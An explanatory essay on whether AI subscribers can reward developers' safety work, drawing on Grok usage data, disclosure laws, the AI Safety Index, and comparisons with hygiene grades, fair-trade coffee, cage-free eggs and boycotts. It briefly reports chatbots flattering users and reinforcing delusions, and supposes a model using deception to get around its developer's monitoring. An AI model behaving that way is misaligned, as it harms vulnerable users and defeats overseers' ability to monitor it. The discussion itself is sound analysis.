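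The growth did not last. X responded to the misuse by restricting some of Grok's functions to paying users, and worldwide downloads fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to Social Media Today. Aaj TV's *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026) reports that Grok fell from second to fifth among chatbot apps by daily users over the same period. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) found in July that daily American users had fallen by 28.2 per cent since April, and that those leaving were mostly casual users.

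One explanation is that loose safeguards attracted people and tighter ones drove them away. Another is that the publicity brought in curious people who soon lost interest, while rivals improved. The later losses came months after the restrictions, which favours the second explanation. Either way, xAI did not lose users overall at the height of the scandal, so its usage figures gave it no commercial reason to act.

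The pressure came largely from people who were not customers. Three senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*). Some people may have left X, since installations of its rival Bluesky rose. Threads, another rival, had overtaken X on phones by early January, with 141.5 million daily users to X's 125 million, but 9to5Mac (2026) attributes this mostly to a longer trend.

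### Regret, long-term satisfaction and parents

The harm an assistant does to its users may come long after they rate it. The assistant should still eventually lose some of those users, which would give the developer a reason to be careful. OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) describes how ChatGPT told a Californian woman, who had not asked for any role play, that she was 42,000 years old and had lived many lives. She found this absurd at first, but it came to feel real as the chatbot repeated it. A rating given during those conversations would not have reflected how she later felt about them.

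Severe harm can also be too rare to affect an average. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In an A/B test with 100,000 people, that would be about 70. If a flattering version harmed all 70 so badly that they never came back, while 1,000 others enjoyed it and began to return every day, the test would record a gain of 930 daily users.

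Time spent using a chatbot is also a poor measure of benefit. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or lonely and troubled people may use chatbots more. Either way, a developer would be wrong to treat these users' long hours as a sign of satisfaction.

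Measuring satisfaction over a longer period could bring what users reward closer to what is good for them. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted in April 2025 that it had relied too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Six months later, the Code Orange memo set a target for daily users instead. OpenAI's spokesperson defends the use of return visits by arguing that people come back to useful products. That is often true, but participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also wanted to come back to the assistant that had made their judgement worse.

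Parents have pushed in the opposite direction from the GPT-4o campaign. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for weeks before killing himself, sued OpenAI. The company acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. It later began alerting parents whose children indicate plans to harm themselves, and by January 2026 it was estimating users' ages in most countries to identify those under 18. The Raines' influence came from a lawsuit and the publicity around it, which a company can't offset by attracting other customers. OpenAI also had a commercial use for the age estimates, because separating adults from teenagers allowed it to plan a less restricted ChatGPT for adults.

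## What buyers can find out about a developer's safety

In April 2025, ChatGPT's users could see the flattery in its answers, but not that OpenAI's release checks included no test for it. Buyers can learn about such checks only from what the developer publishes and from outsiders.

### What users can judge for themselves

Users soon notice if an assistant is rude or slow, but they cannot tell from using it, even for years, how well the developer tested it for dangerous capabilities. Economists call this kind of attribute a credence quality.

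Even a clean record is weak evidence, because serious accidents would be rare at a careless company too. Suppose a careless developer has a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic accident each year and a careful one has a 0.1 per cent chance. A buyer thinks at first that a developer is equally likely to be either. After five years without an accident, the probability that it is careful is

0.999⁵ ÷ (0.999⁵ + 0.99⁵) ≈ 0.51

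so the buyer has learned almost nothing.

Users can see when an assistant refuses a request, but refusals are a poor guide to the developer's other safety practices. An assistant that won't explain how to mix cleaning products may come from a developer that tests carefully or from one that added a crude filter the week before release.

People nevertheless form firm views about which company to trust. In Zou's survey, 76 per cent of Claude's users placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41 per cent of people who had heard of it but did not use it. Zou concludes that using Claude leads people to trust it, though people who already trusted it may also have been more likely to try it. Either way, users can't have learned much about Anthropic's tests for biological weapons from getting good answers.

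### Why sellers stop providing quality that buyers cannot check

In his 1970 article *The Market for "Lemons"*, the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to describe what happens to a market when buyers cannot judge quality. Suppose half the cars for sale are good and worth 10,000 dollars to a buyer, and half are bad and worth 4,000. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they offer the average, 7,000. Owners who want at least 8,000 for a good car keep it. Buyers then realise that only bad cars are left, and the price falls to 4,000. Good cars go unsold even though buyers would have paid 10,000 for a car they knew was good.

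When customers can't check quality, an AI developer can lower it rather than leave the market. Suppose customers would pay 30 dollars a year more for an assistant whose developer tests it thoroughly, and the testing costs 20 dollars per customer. If customers could check, a developer that tested would gain up to 10 dollars on each. If they can't check and believe that half of all developers test, they will pay any developer only 15 dollars extra. A developer that tests then loses 5 dollars per customer, while one that doesn't keeps the 15. As developers stop testing and customers come to expect this, the extra payment disappears.

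Developers do test their models, for other reasons. Akerlof's argument implies only that customers will not pay them properly for it.

Akerlof also pointed out that guarantees and brand names can solve the problem. A guarantee can cover a faulty gearbox, but no developer could compensate everyone harmed by a catastrophe. A brand name gives a company a reputation to lose, which protects buyers of AI only if somebody discovers that its quality is poor and tells them.

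### What developers have to publish

A large developer usually releases an important new model with a system card, a document that describes the tests it ran and their results. Most leading companies also have a safety framework, which explains which dangerous capabilities they look for and what they will do if they find them. Both began as voluntary practices.

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, now requires some developers to publish risk reports and safety frameworks (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report by the time it releases the model. The report must summarise the company's assessment of catastrophic risks, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Those companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework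 and follow it. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, about ten minutes of OpenAI's revenue, for each violation.

Customers will not learn everything important from these documents. The law does not prescribe particular tests, and companies may black out passages to protect trade secrets or security. The required risk assessments need only cover catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. They therefore need not cover how an assistant treats a suicidal teenager.

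Developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, but to California's Office of Emergency Services rather than to the public. The office's annual report on these incidents is anonymised, so a subscriber might read that a model had used deception to get around its developer's monitoring without finding out whether it was the one they pay for. Every three months, large developers also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

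New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice send the most detailed information to the EU's AI Office. They must give the office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. These duties apply only to the most advanced models, but they cover more kinds of harm than the American laws, including large-scale manipulation, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

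An independent evaluation would help buyers more than another document from the developer. CSIS found that Illinois requires developers to get one, while California and New York only require them to disclose whether they did. New York's lawmakers removed a requirement for independent evaluation from their bill after fierce opposition.

These laws mainly serve governments. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for future policy, with companies disclosing what they do and public bodies verifying it. Ziosi and colleagues think California still needs to get better at evaluating models. Buyers can benefit indirectly if journalists and researchers read companies' disclosures for them.

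### The AI Safety Index

The best-known attempt to grade companies on this material is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. Its sources were published documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. It grouped the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains.

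Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. They decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get an overall score.

| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
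|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | F | D− | F | D | F | F | D |

The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D− overall, and DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. Microsoft is not in the index, so Copilot users can't look up a grade for it.

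The results are more useful to some buyers than to others. A parent comparing Claude with Grok under "current harms" finds a B− and an F. Someone choosing between Claude and ChatGPT because of catastrophic risks finds a D+ for both under "existential safety", which covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems.

The index's main weakness is that most of its evidence comes from the companies it grades. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify their individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also has trouble distinguishing a company that takes few precautions from one that takes many and publishes little. Companies rarely disclose, for example, how much they spend protecting their models from theft. The current-harms grades rely heavily on benchmarks and probably understate harms such as psychosis and self-harm.

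Outsiders cannot check the grading in detail, because each expert chose different weights and the individual grades are confidential. Some indicators measure a company's opinions or cooperation more than its precautions. One records whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and another whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

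A single grade also combines issues that a buyer may want to judge separately. The journalist Nihal Krishan points out in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026) that Anthropic came first even though the reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements". These included a reported link to a strike on an Iranian school that killed around 120 girls. The overall C+ could easily mislead a customer who cares most about military use. The trade site eWeek notes in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

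The index is still better than nothing for a buyer with no time to read system cards. It compiled evidence that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier commitments to pause development, which was the main subject of Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Customers who had chosen one of these companies because of such a commitment would want to know that.

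### What people know and would pay for

There is little sign that ordinary buyers use this information. In Zou's survey, more than 80 per cent of users were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but about 60 per cent did not know whether their assistant trained on them. People who do not know this about their own account are unlikely to have compared safety frameworks.

Knowledge seems to affect what people do. The survey counted how many of five privacy measures each user had taken, such as deleting their history or using temporary chats. Users who knew their assistant's training policy had taken an average of 0.34 more measures than otherwise similar users who did not. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more. But people who intended to protect themselves may have looked up the policy for that reason, so informing everyone else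 might have a smaller effect.

Zou also ran a choice experiment to measure how much users value privacy. Each participant chose six times between two invented plans, and could also take neither. The plans varied randomly in price, whether people at the company could read conversations, whether the company trained on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. If a feature changes people's choices as much as a 5 dollar price difference does, it is worth about 5 dollars to them.

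On average, people valued keeping human reviewers out at 11.20 dollars a month, avoiding sponsored answers at 6.46 dollars, and keeping their data out of training at 2.97 dollars. For highly sensitive tasks, the value they placed on keeping reviewers out rose to 15.24 dollars. Price was still the most common main reason for a choice, at 38 per cent.

These amounts are large compared with a 20-dollar subscription, but people often say in surveys that they would pay more than they actually do. Only 18 per cent of the users had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. All three features protect the person paying, and the experiment included no safeguard against misuse or catastrophe, so it doesn't measure what users would pay to protect strangers.

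*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports that most Americans surveyed would not give a chatbot access to their email or search history in return for personalised features, even ones worth $200. They were willing to share only their chatbot history.

In the experiment behind *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), people bid for a label guaranteeing that a personalised AI service would leak no data. The average bid was close to the amount that would have been best for them financially. Real certificates can't rule out leaks, and no certificate could rule out a model contributing to a disaster. Buyers would probably pay less for a label that only reduced the risk by an unknown amount.

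### Restaurants, cars and airlines

In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in their windows. Inspectors already scored restaurants out of 100, and the new cards converted those scores to letters, with an A for 90 or more. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose and customers became more sensitive to hygiene. Restaurants with an A gained revenue relative to those with lower grades, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20 per cent.

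In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho and two co-authors disputed the health result. Using more hospital data, they found that Southern California had had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history shortly before the grades began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. They also found the same apparent effect when they applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

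Ho and his co-authors have the stronger case on illness, but their criticism does not show that restaurants ignored the grades. An unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90 after the cards appeared, so some of the rise in scores may have come from lenient inspectors.

Crash tests measure safety more directly. The American road-safety regulator has published results since the late 1970s. It switched to star ratings in the 1990s, and the stars have appeared on new cars' window stickers since 2007. By then nearly all new cars received four or five stars in the frontal test, so the regulator made its tests harder. Manufacturers had clearly learned to build cars that did well in them, although laws requiring airbags and other equipment also made cars safer.

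Airline passengers hear about crashes. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (1988), Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman examined what serious accidents cost American airlines. After an accident, the airline's shares lost about 1 per cent of their value on average, far less than the accident cost society. Passengers hardly responded to accidents before the government deregulated fares and routes in 1978, but there were some signs of a response afterwards, when airlines competed more freely.

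The Boeing 737 MAX shows that passengers may have little to do with the penalty for unsafe design. After two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, regulators grounded the aircraft, for 20 months in the United States. Boeing lost billions of dollars because it could not deliver planes and had to compensate airlines. Passengers could not have boycotted the aircraft during that time because no American airline was allowed to fly them on it.

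### Would an AI rating work in the same way?

The Los Angeles grades and the crash-test stars reached buyers in a form they could use. A diner saw one letter on the way into a restaurant, inspectors had measured something definite, and there was usually another restaurant nearby.

AI products have good alternatives, and many subscribers switch between them readily. The Future of Life Institute's letter grades are easy for anyone to understand. However, a buyer worried about catastrophe has only poor options, because the best grade in that area is a D+.

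People do not see safety grades when they choose an AI product. A new subscriber sees the price and usage limits, and an app store adds an average star rating, which reflects how much users liked the app. Organisations can learn more because they can demand a system card or an outside test report before signing a contract.

Measurement is the hardest condition to meet. An inspector can measure a fridge's temperature, and a laboratory can repeat a crash test with the same model of car. Testers could check some parts of AI safety in a similar way, for instance by posing as teenagers in crisis and counting how often each assistant responds well. But they cannot stage a catastrophe to see which developer prevents it, so they have to judge each developer's precautions, and experts disagree about which precautions would work.

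AI models also change faster than restaurants or cars. The index comes out about every six months, and OpenAI released Astra after the latest edition's evidence cutoff.

The most promising rating for consumers would therefore cover one narrow issue, such as how assistants treat distressed users. Testers would assess each new model, and the app store would show the result. The rating would work mainly because parents and users want that protection for themselves, as diners want to avoid food poisoning.

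### Better grades without better safety

A developer that chooses what to disclose will prefer to publish its good results. Economic theory suggests that this should not mislead buyers. If the safest company publishes its test results, buyers will assume that the silent ones are worse. The second safest then gains by publishing too, so that buyers don't mistake it for one of the worst, and this continues until only the worst company is silent.

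Voluntary disclosure works only if it is inexpensive and truthful, and if buyers notice what is missing. In laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, published in 2021, people were not suspicious enough when information was withheld. Someone buying an AI product would have to be an expert to notice that a 200-page system card left out a test. A developer can also run ten tests on a model and give most space to the three with reassuring results.

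Once a rating exists, companies can work on whatever it measures. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, began testing cars by crashing the front corner on the driver's side into a barrier. Manufacturers strengthened their cars, and many earned the top rating. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had the top rating, and only one did well enough to earn it on that side too. Some manufacturers had reinforced mainly the side that the institute tested. The institute then began to rate the passenger's side as well.

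EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, made a similar complaint about another rating, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It argued that the questions gave too much weight to things companies could easily fix on paper without any real change.

The AI Safety Index has the same vulnerability. The overall score is the average of six domain scores, so raising one domain by a full grade adds a sixth of a point. If xAI rose from a D to a C in information sharing alone, its overall score would rise from 0.65 to about 0.82, and its grade from F to D−. It could do much of this by publishing documents it already has. OpenAI is only 0.02 points short of a C+. The Future of Life Institute lists ways each company could improve its score "with relatively modest effort", ranging from publishing a whistleblower policy to building a substantial safety team.

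Publishing a safety framework can still change what a large developer does later, because California can penalise it for breaking its own rules, and employees and journalists can compare its actions with its promises. This also gives the company a reason to promise less, since a commitment to "appropriate safeguards" is much harder to break than one that names a test, a threshold and a date.

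## What ethical labels have changed in other markets

Unlike AI products, fair-trade coffee carries a label backed by a written standard and regular inspections. The scheme began in the Netherlands in 1988, when coffee prices were low. Dragusanu, Montero and Nunn (2022) explain its two main rules in *The Effects of Fair Trade Certification*. Anyone who buys coffee as fair trade must pay at least a minimum price, however low the market price falls. The minimum was 1.40 dollars a pound for ordinary beans when the paper was written. The buyer must also pay a premium of 20 cents a pound, which growers spend on shared projects such as schools, clinics and better equipment.

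Economists have measured how much of the extra money shoppers pay for ethically labelled goods reaches farms after passing through shops, importers and mills.

### Survey answers and real purchases

Most people say they would pay more for ethical goods. In a 1999 American survey, 76 per cent said they would pay 25 dollars for a 20-dollar garment if it was certified as not made in a sweatshop. In a 2006 survey, more than three-quarters of coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound extra for fair-trade coffee, and over half said they would pay a dollar or more extra. A few years later, fair-trade coffee still had just over 3 per cent of the American retail market.

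Some of this gap may exist because many shops did not stock the coffee. But people can also give the ethical answer in a survey without spending any money, and few like to admit that they would choose the shirt made in a sweatshop. Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015), who cite these figures in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, therefore tested real purchases in 26 shops of a New England grocery chain.

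The experiment used the chain's two best-selling fair-trade coffees, which customers scooped from bins. For four weeks, half the shops put a fair-trade label on these bins. The other half put up a label of the same size and colour that carried only the brand name, because any new label might attract attention. The shops then swapped labels for another four weeks. Sales of the two coffees were about 10 per cent higher with the fair-trade label.

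In a second experiment, the shops took turns charging a dollar a pound more for both coffees, with a sign linking the higher price to fair trade. Sales of the French roast hardly changed when its price rose from $11.99 to $12.99, but sales of the cheaper blend fell by about 30 per cent when its price rose from $10.99 to $11.99. Many of the blend's buyers seem to have switched to the only other coffee at $10.99, which had no label.

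The result for the French roast is imprecise. Hainmueller and colleagues' range of plausible price elasticities runs from −1.55 to +2.12, so the price increase could have cut sales by as much as 13 per cent. That would still be much less than the fall of about a third implied by the coffee's normal elasticity of about −4.

In *Is There Consumer Demand for Fair Labor Standards?*, Hiscox and Smyth found an even stronger response in 2005 at ABC Carpet and Home, an expensive furnishings shop in Manhattan. They put a "Fair and Square" sign about good working conditions beside one of two brands of candles and one of two brands of towels. With the sign alone, sales of the labelled brands rose by around 10 per cent, though this could have been chance. When the shop also raised those brands' prices by 10 and then 20 per cent, their sales were between 16 and 33 per cent above normal.

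It is odd for sales to rise with the price. Shoppers may have found the claim more believable at a higher price, or taken the price as a sign of better towels. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the shop never raised the price of an unlabelled brand. The shop's customers could afford high prices and probably cared more about social causes than most Americans do.

All four brands had assured the shop that they met the same labour standards, and the researchers chose arbitrarily which ones to label. Customers who switched away from the unlabelled candles therefore took sales from a factory whose labour standards were no worse than its rival's. Similarly, an AI developer that advertises its safety tests could win customers from one that runs identical tests but doesn't mention them.

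Hiscox and Smyth also describe an earlier experiment with socks in a Michigan department store. 43 per cent of customers chose socks with a label about good working conditions over identical unlabelled socks at the same price. About 25 per cent did when the labelled socks cost more. The goods and shoppers differed from those in the surveys, but a quarter is a more realistic guess than three-quarters at how many people will pay extra.

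### From the shelf to the farm

The minimum price helps growers only when they can sell their coffee as fair trade, and often they can't. In a study of a large association of coffee co-operatives in Central America, de Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet (2015), in *Fair Trade and Free Entry*, examined its sales from 1997 to 2009. The association had certified all its coffee, but in no year did it sell more than 28 per cent of it as fair trade. The rest went at the ordinary market price. The average gain on each certified pound was therefore

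share sold as fair trade × (fair-trade price − market price) − cost of certification

Between 2001 and 2003, coffee was so cheap that the fair-trade price was about 60 cents a pound above the market price. The association could sell only about a sixth of its coffee at that price, so its members gained at most 10.4 cents per certified pound. Between 2005 and 2009, the market price was above the fair-trade minimum and the average gain fell to 1.8 cents. Certification cost about 3 cents a pound, so the growers lost 1.2 cents. Over the whole period they made a net gain of 2.5 cents a pound, which de Janvry and colleagues estimate was worth 20 to 50 dollars a year to a typical Guatemalan grower.

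Free entry may limit how much co-operatives gain from fair-trade certification. When the fair-trade price is far above the market price, more co-operatives pay to join the scheme. Shoppers do not buy more fair-trade coffee just because more is available, so each co-operative sells a smaller share of its crop under the label. Co-operatives keep joining until the gain they expect roughly equals the cost of joining. Certifiers earn a fee for each certification, so they have no reason to turn co-operatives away.

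Dragusanu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Costa Rica, using records of every coffee mill in the country from 1999 to 2014. They compared each mill before and after certification, and years when the minimum price was above the market price with years when it was not. For each cent by which the fair-trade price exceeded the market price, certified mills received only 0.11 cents more on average. This suggests they sold about 11 per cent of their eligible coffee as fair trade.

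Household surveys showed that in districts with an average amount of certification, farm owners' incomes were 2.2 per cent higher than they would have been with none. Intermediaries, who transport, store and sell the coffee, earned 2.6 per cent less, probably because farmers' co-operatives took over some of their work. Intermediaries earn about 40 per cent more than farm owners, so this reduced inequality. But the researchers found no gain for pickers and labourers, who are the industry's poorest people and 61 per cent of its workforce. School enrolment did not rise either, although Costa Rican co-operatives often spend the premium on schools and scholarships.

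These are short-run effects, and growers may also benefit over time from credit and steadier relationships with buyers. Still, shoppers who pay extra to help poor coffee pickers have mostly helped the growers who employ them.

An AI safety label could attract developers in the same way until none of them could charge extra for it. This would matter less than it does for coffee, because fair trade is meant to raise growers' incomes and fails if competition uses up the premium. A safety label would be meant to change how developers work, and if they all met a demanding standard, the public would be safer even if nobody earned a premium. But developers might drop the label once it stopped paying for itself, or lobby for a cheaper standard. Some Guatemalan co-operatives dropped their certification after 2006, when coffee prices had recovered, and all of them cited its cost as the main reason.

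### Cage-free eggs

American egg farming has changed much more than coffee farming. About 6 per cent of laying hens in the United States lived outside cages in 2014, and about 40 per cent did by early 2024. Shoppers had been able to buy cage-free eggs for years before that increase, but the promises by large companies and the laws in several states were new.

In 2015, after long pressure from animal-welfare groups, McDonald's announced that it would stop using eggs from caged hens in the United States and Canada within ten years. About 200 other companies soon made similar promises. Some kept them, as McDonald's did in the United States, but others scaled them back. The supermarket chain Kroger, for instance, had planned to sell only cage-free eggs by 2025 but later lowered its target to about 70 per cent by 2030.

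In 2018, 63 per cent of Californian voters approved a ban on selling eggs from caged hens, which took effect in 2022. Massachusetts, Washington, Oregon and Nevada also had bans in force by the start of 2024. Together the five states have about 18 per cent of the US population.

These figures allow a rough division of the credit. If shoppers' own demand had stayed at 6 per cent everywhere, and people in the five states eat as many eggs as other Americans, the laws added about 17 percentage points:

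18 per cent of the population × the 94 per cent of eggs that were not already cage-free ≈ 17

That leaves 17 points of the 34-point rise for company promises and any growth in shoppers' demand, which are hard to separate because once a restaurant chain switches, its customers eat cage-free eggs whether they care or not. The calculation also attributes to the laws some changes that companies in those states would have made anyway. Even so, shoppers' choices between cartons can hardly have caused most of the rise. Their earlier purchases did help indirectly, by supporting the first cage-free farms and showing companies that some customers cared.

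Many Californians must have voted to ban eggs that they were still buying. This need not be hypocrisy, as a model by Becchetti and Salustri (2016), in *The political economy of the vote with the wallet*, makes clear. Each of *n* buyers chooses between a responsible product and a conventional one that costs *c* less. If everybody chooses the responsible product, each person gains a benefit *b*, such as cleaner air. One person's purchase supplies only 1/*n* of this. A responsible buyer also gets some personal satisfaction, *a*, and so chooses the responsible product only if

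*b* ÷ *n* + *a* > *c*

Suppose the responsible product costs 10 dollars more a year, choosing it gives a buyer satisfaction worth 2 dollars, and each buyer would receive a benefit worth 30 dollars if everyone chose it. With two buyers, each gains 15 + 2 = 17 dollars from their own purchase, which is more than the extra 10 dollars it costs. With a million buyers, each gains only the 2 dollars of satisfaction and a tiny fraction of a cent, so nobody buys it, even though each would be 22 dollars better off if everyone did. A buyer can therefore sensibly refuse to pay extra alone and still vote for a law that makes everyone pay. Becchetti and Salustri suggest a milder remedy, in which the government taxes buyers of the conventional product and gives the money to buyers of the responsible one.

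### Markets in the laboratory

In a real shop, it is hard to tell whether people pay extra out of concern for others or because they expect a better product. Economists can rule out the second reason by setting up a small market in which two products differ only in the harm they cause.

Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, ran an experiment in Switzerland in which participants played firms and consumers. A firm could produce cheaply, at a financial loss to a third person who had no say in the trade, or pay more for a method that reduced that loss. Many firms chose the more expensive method and many consumers paid more for the product, and this continued as trading went on. However, consumers in the market showed less concern for the third person than people who made a similar choice outside a market.

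A later experiment, from 2019, confirmed that many people will pay to avoid the harm. FORRT's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that the experiment also compared harm concentrated on a few people with harm spread over many, and that people behaved only slightly differently between the two.

Other researchers have tested whether talking about the harm makes people more responsible. In experiments at the University of Zurich, nearly 2,500 people traded in 187 markets, according to a press release on idw, a German science news service. Participants behaved more responsibly after a public discussion, even when doing so cost them money.

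In *Public Discourse, Norm Adherence, and Socially Responsible Behavior*, Arregui Alegria, Gokmen and van Veldhuizen (2025) report an experiment at Lund University in Sweden on who has to discuss the consequences of trades for trading to become more responsible. Before trading began, they let only the buyers, only the sellers, both groups or nobody discuss those consequences. The share of responsible trades rose slightly when both groups took part, but not when only one did.

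Lund University's *Can social awareness campaigns make markets more responsible?* suggests that sellers will not offer a costlier product unless they expect people to buy it, and buyers cannot choose it unless somebody offers it. A joint discussion can give buyers and sellers confidence that the other side will take part, although in the study it did not always persuade people to give up money.

AI users who discuss safety only among themselves resemble the buyers-only group. Before setting a release date, a developer could join the conversation by asking its customers whether they would stay through a two-month delay for more testing, although monthly subscribers who said yes could still easily cancel.

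### How AI subscriptions compare with coffee and eggs

Price is less of an obstacle to ethical choice for AI subscriptions than for coffee. The coffee shoppers who supported fair trade in the second experiment had to pay 8 or 9 per cent more, which would be about 1.70 dollars a month on a 20-dollar subscription. But OpenAI and Anthropic both charge 20 dollars, so a subscriber can switch for safety reasons without paying more, though the switch may mean a weaker model or a tighter usage limit. At equal prices, the safer developer earns no more from each customer, so it has to attract more customers to recover any extra safety costs.

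Safety claims about AI are harder to verify. An inspector can see whether a hen lives in a cage, and an auditor can compare a coffee contract with the minimum price, but ratings of AI developers still depend largely on the companies' own documents. The candle experiment suggests that some customers would respond to an unverified claim, which would reward developers for advertising their safety whether or not they had improved it.

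Whether shoppers have more reason to care about AI safety than about ethical coffee or eggs depends on the kind of safety. They have more reason to care about a safeguard for distressed users, which may protect a subscriber's own child, than about coffee growers and hens, which are strangers to them. Catastrophic risks are less likely to motivate them. It is somewhat encouraging that spreading harm over many people hardly reduced participants' concern in the laboratory, but those participants knew the harm would happen. An AI disaster may never occur, and experts dispute how likely it is.

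AI compares least favourably with other markets on the link between one purchase and one unit of harm. A hen lays roughly 290 eggs a year, so someone who switches to cage-free eggs spares a hen about 15 days in a cage for every dozen, minus whatever part other buyers offset through the dampening that Kaufmann and colleagues describe. An AI subscription has no equivalent, because a developer tests a model once for all its users. If a tenth of egg buyers switch, they can achieve roughly a tenth of what all of them could, whereas a tenth of ChatGPT's subscribers might leave and change nothing, or might push OpenAI into adopting a safeguard that protects all the model's users and many other people.

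## What boycotts have done to companies in other markets

A boycott usually seeks one decision from one company, such as withdrawing an advertisement or dropping a supplier. Customers may stop buying, investors may sell the company's shares because they expect lower profits, or bad publicity may continue until managers want to end it. These effects do not always occur together. When musicians and listeners called for a boycott in January 2022, the music service Spotify lost no measurable number of paying subscribers. But its shares fell 12 per cent at about the same time, and within days it promised to add warnings to podcasts that discussed Covid-19.

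### Did Americans boycott French wine?

In early 2003, France opposed the American plan to invade Iraq, and US politicians and television hosts called for a boycott of French wine. Sales fell, but economists disagree about whether the boycott was the cause. Chavis and Leslie used weekly supermarket sales in four cities and estimated that the boycott cut sales by 26 per cent at its peak and by 13 per cent over six months. *French Wine and the U.S. Boycott of 2003* (Ashenfelter, Ciccarella and Shatz, 2007) used data on nearly 4,700 wines from across the country and found no effect.

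French wine's share of supermarket wine revenue fell from 3.11 per cent in the sixteen weeks before the boycott to 2.55 per cent in the sixteen weeks after it began, but seasonal buying and an existing decline explain about 0.52 of the 0.56 percentage points lost. Americans buy more French wine, especially Champagne, between November and January. Twelve of the sixteen weeks before the boycott fell in that season, which raised the average share for those weeks by about 0.37 points. French wine's share had also been falling by about 0.04 points every four weeks since 2001, which accounts for another 0.15 points of the drop between the two periods.

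The result depends partly on the start date chosen for the boycott. Chavis and Leslie dated it from the start of the war in mid-March, while Ashenfelter and colleagues dated it from late January because the press was already discussing a boycott in February. When Ashenfelter and colleagues tried a later start, French wine's share fell by about a tenth after allowing for the season and the trend, but the fall disappeared when they analysed individual wines. They suggest that opponents of the war had bought extra French wine in February and so bought less in the spring. This is plausible, but it rests on unusually high sales in one four-week period.

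Sales can also stay stable when a boycott and a buycott of similar size cancel out, as Ashenfelter and colleagues acknowledge. Americans were deeply divided over the war, and some bought French wine to support France. Danes were much more united in 1995, when France tested nuclear weapons in the Pacific. Every Danish political party protested, and a large retail chain stopped selling French products. Sales of French wine in Denmark fell, even after researchers adjusted for the season and the existing decline.

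American shoppers may also have punished the wrong companies. Sonal Pandya and Rajkumar Venkatesan found that supermarket brands that merely sounded French lost sales too, according to the University of Virginia's *Study Tracks U.S. Boycott of French-Sounding Products During 2003 Iraq War*.

### When supporters buy more

Purchases by supporters outweighed the boycott of Goya, an American maker of Latin food. In July 2020 its chief executive, Robert Unanue, praised President Trump at the White House. Latino leaders called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters called for a buycott. Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu (2022), in *Frontiers: Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*, found that Goya's sales rose by 22 per cent, but that the increase disappeared within three weeks.

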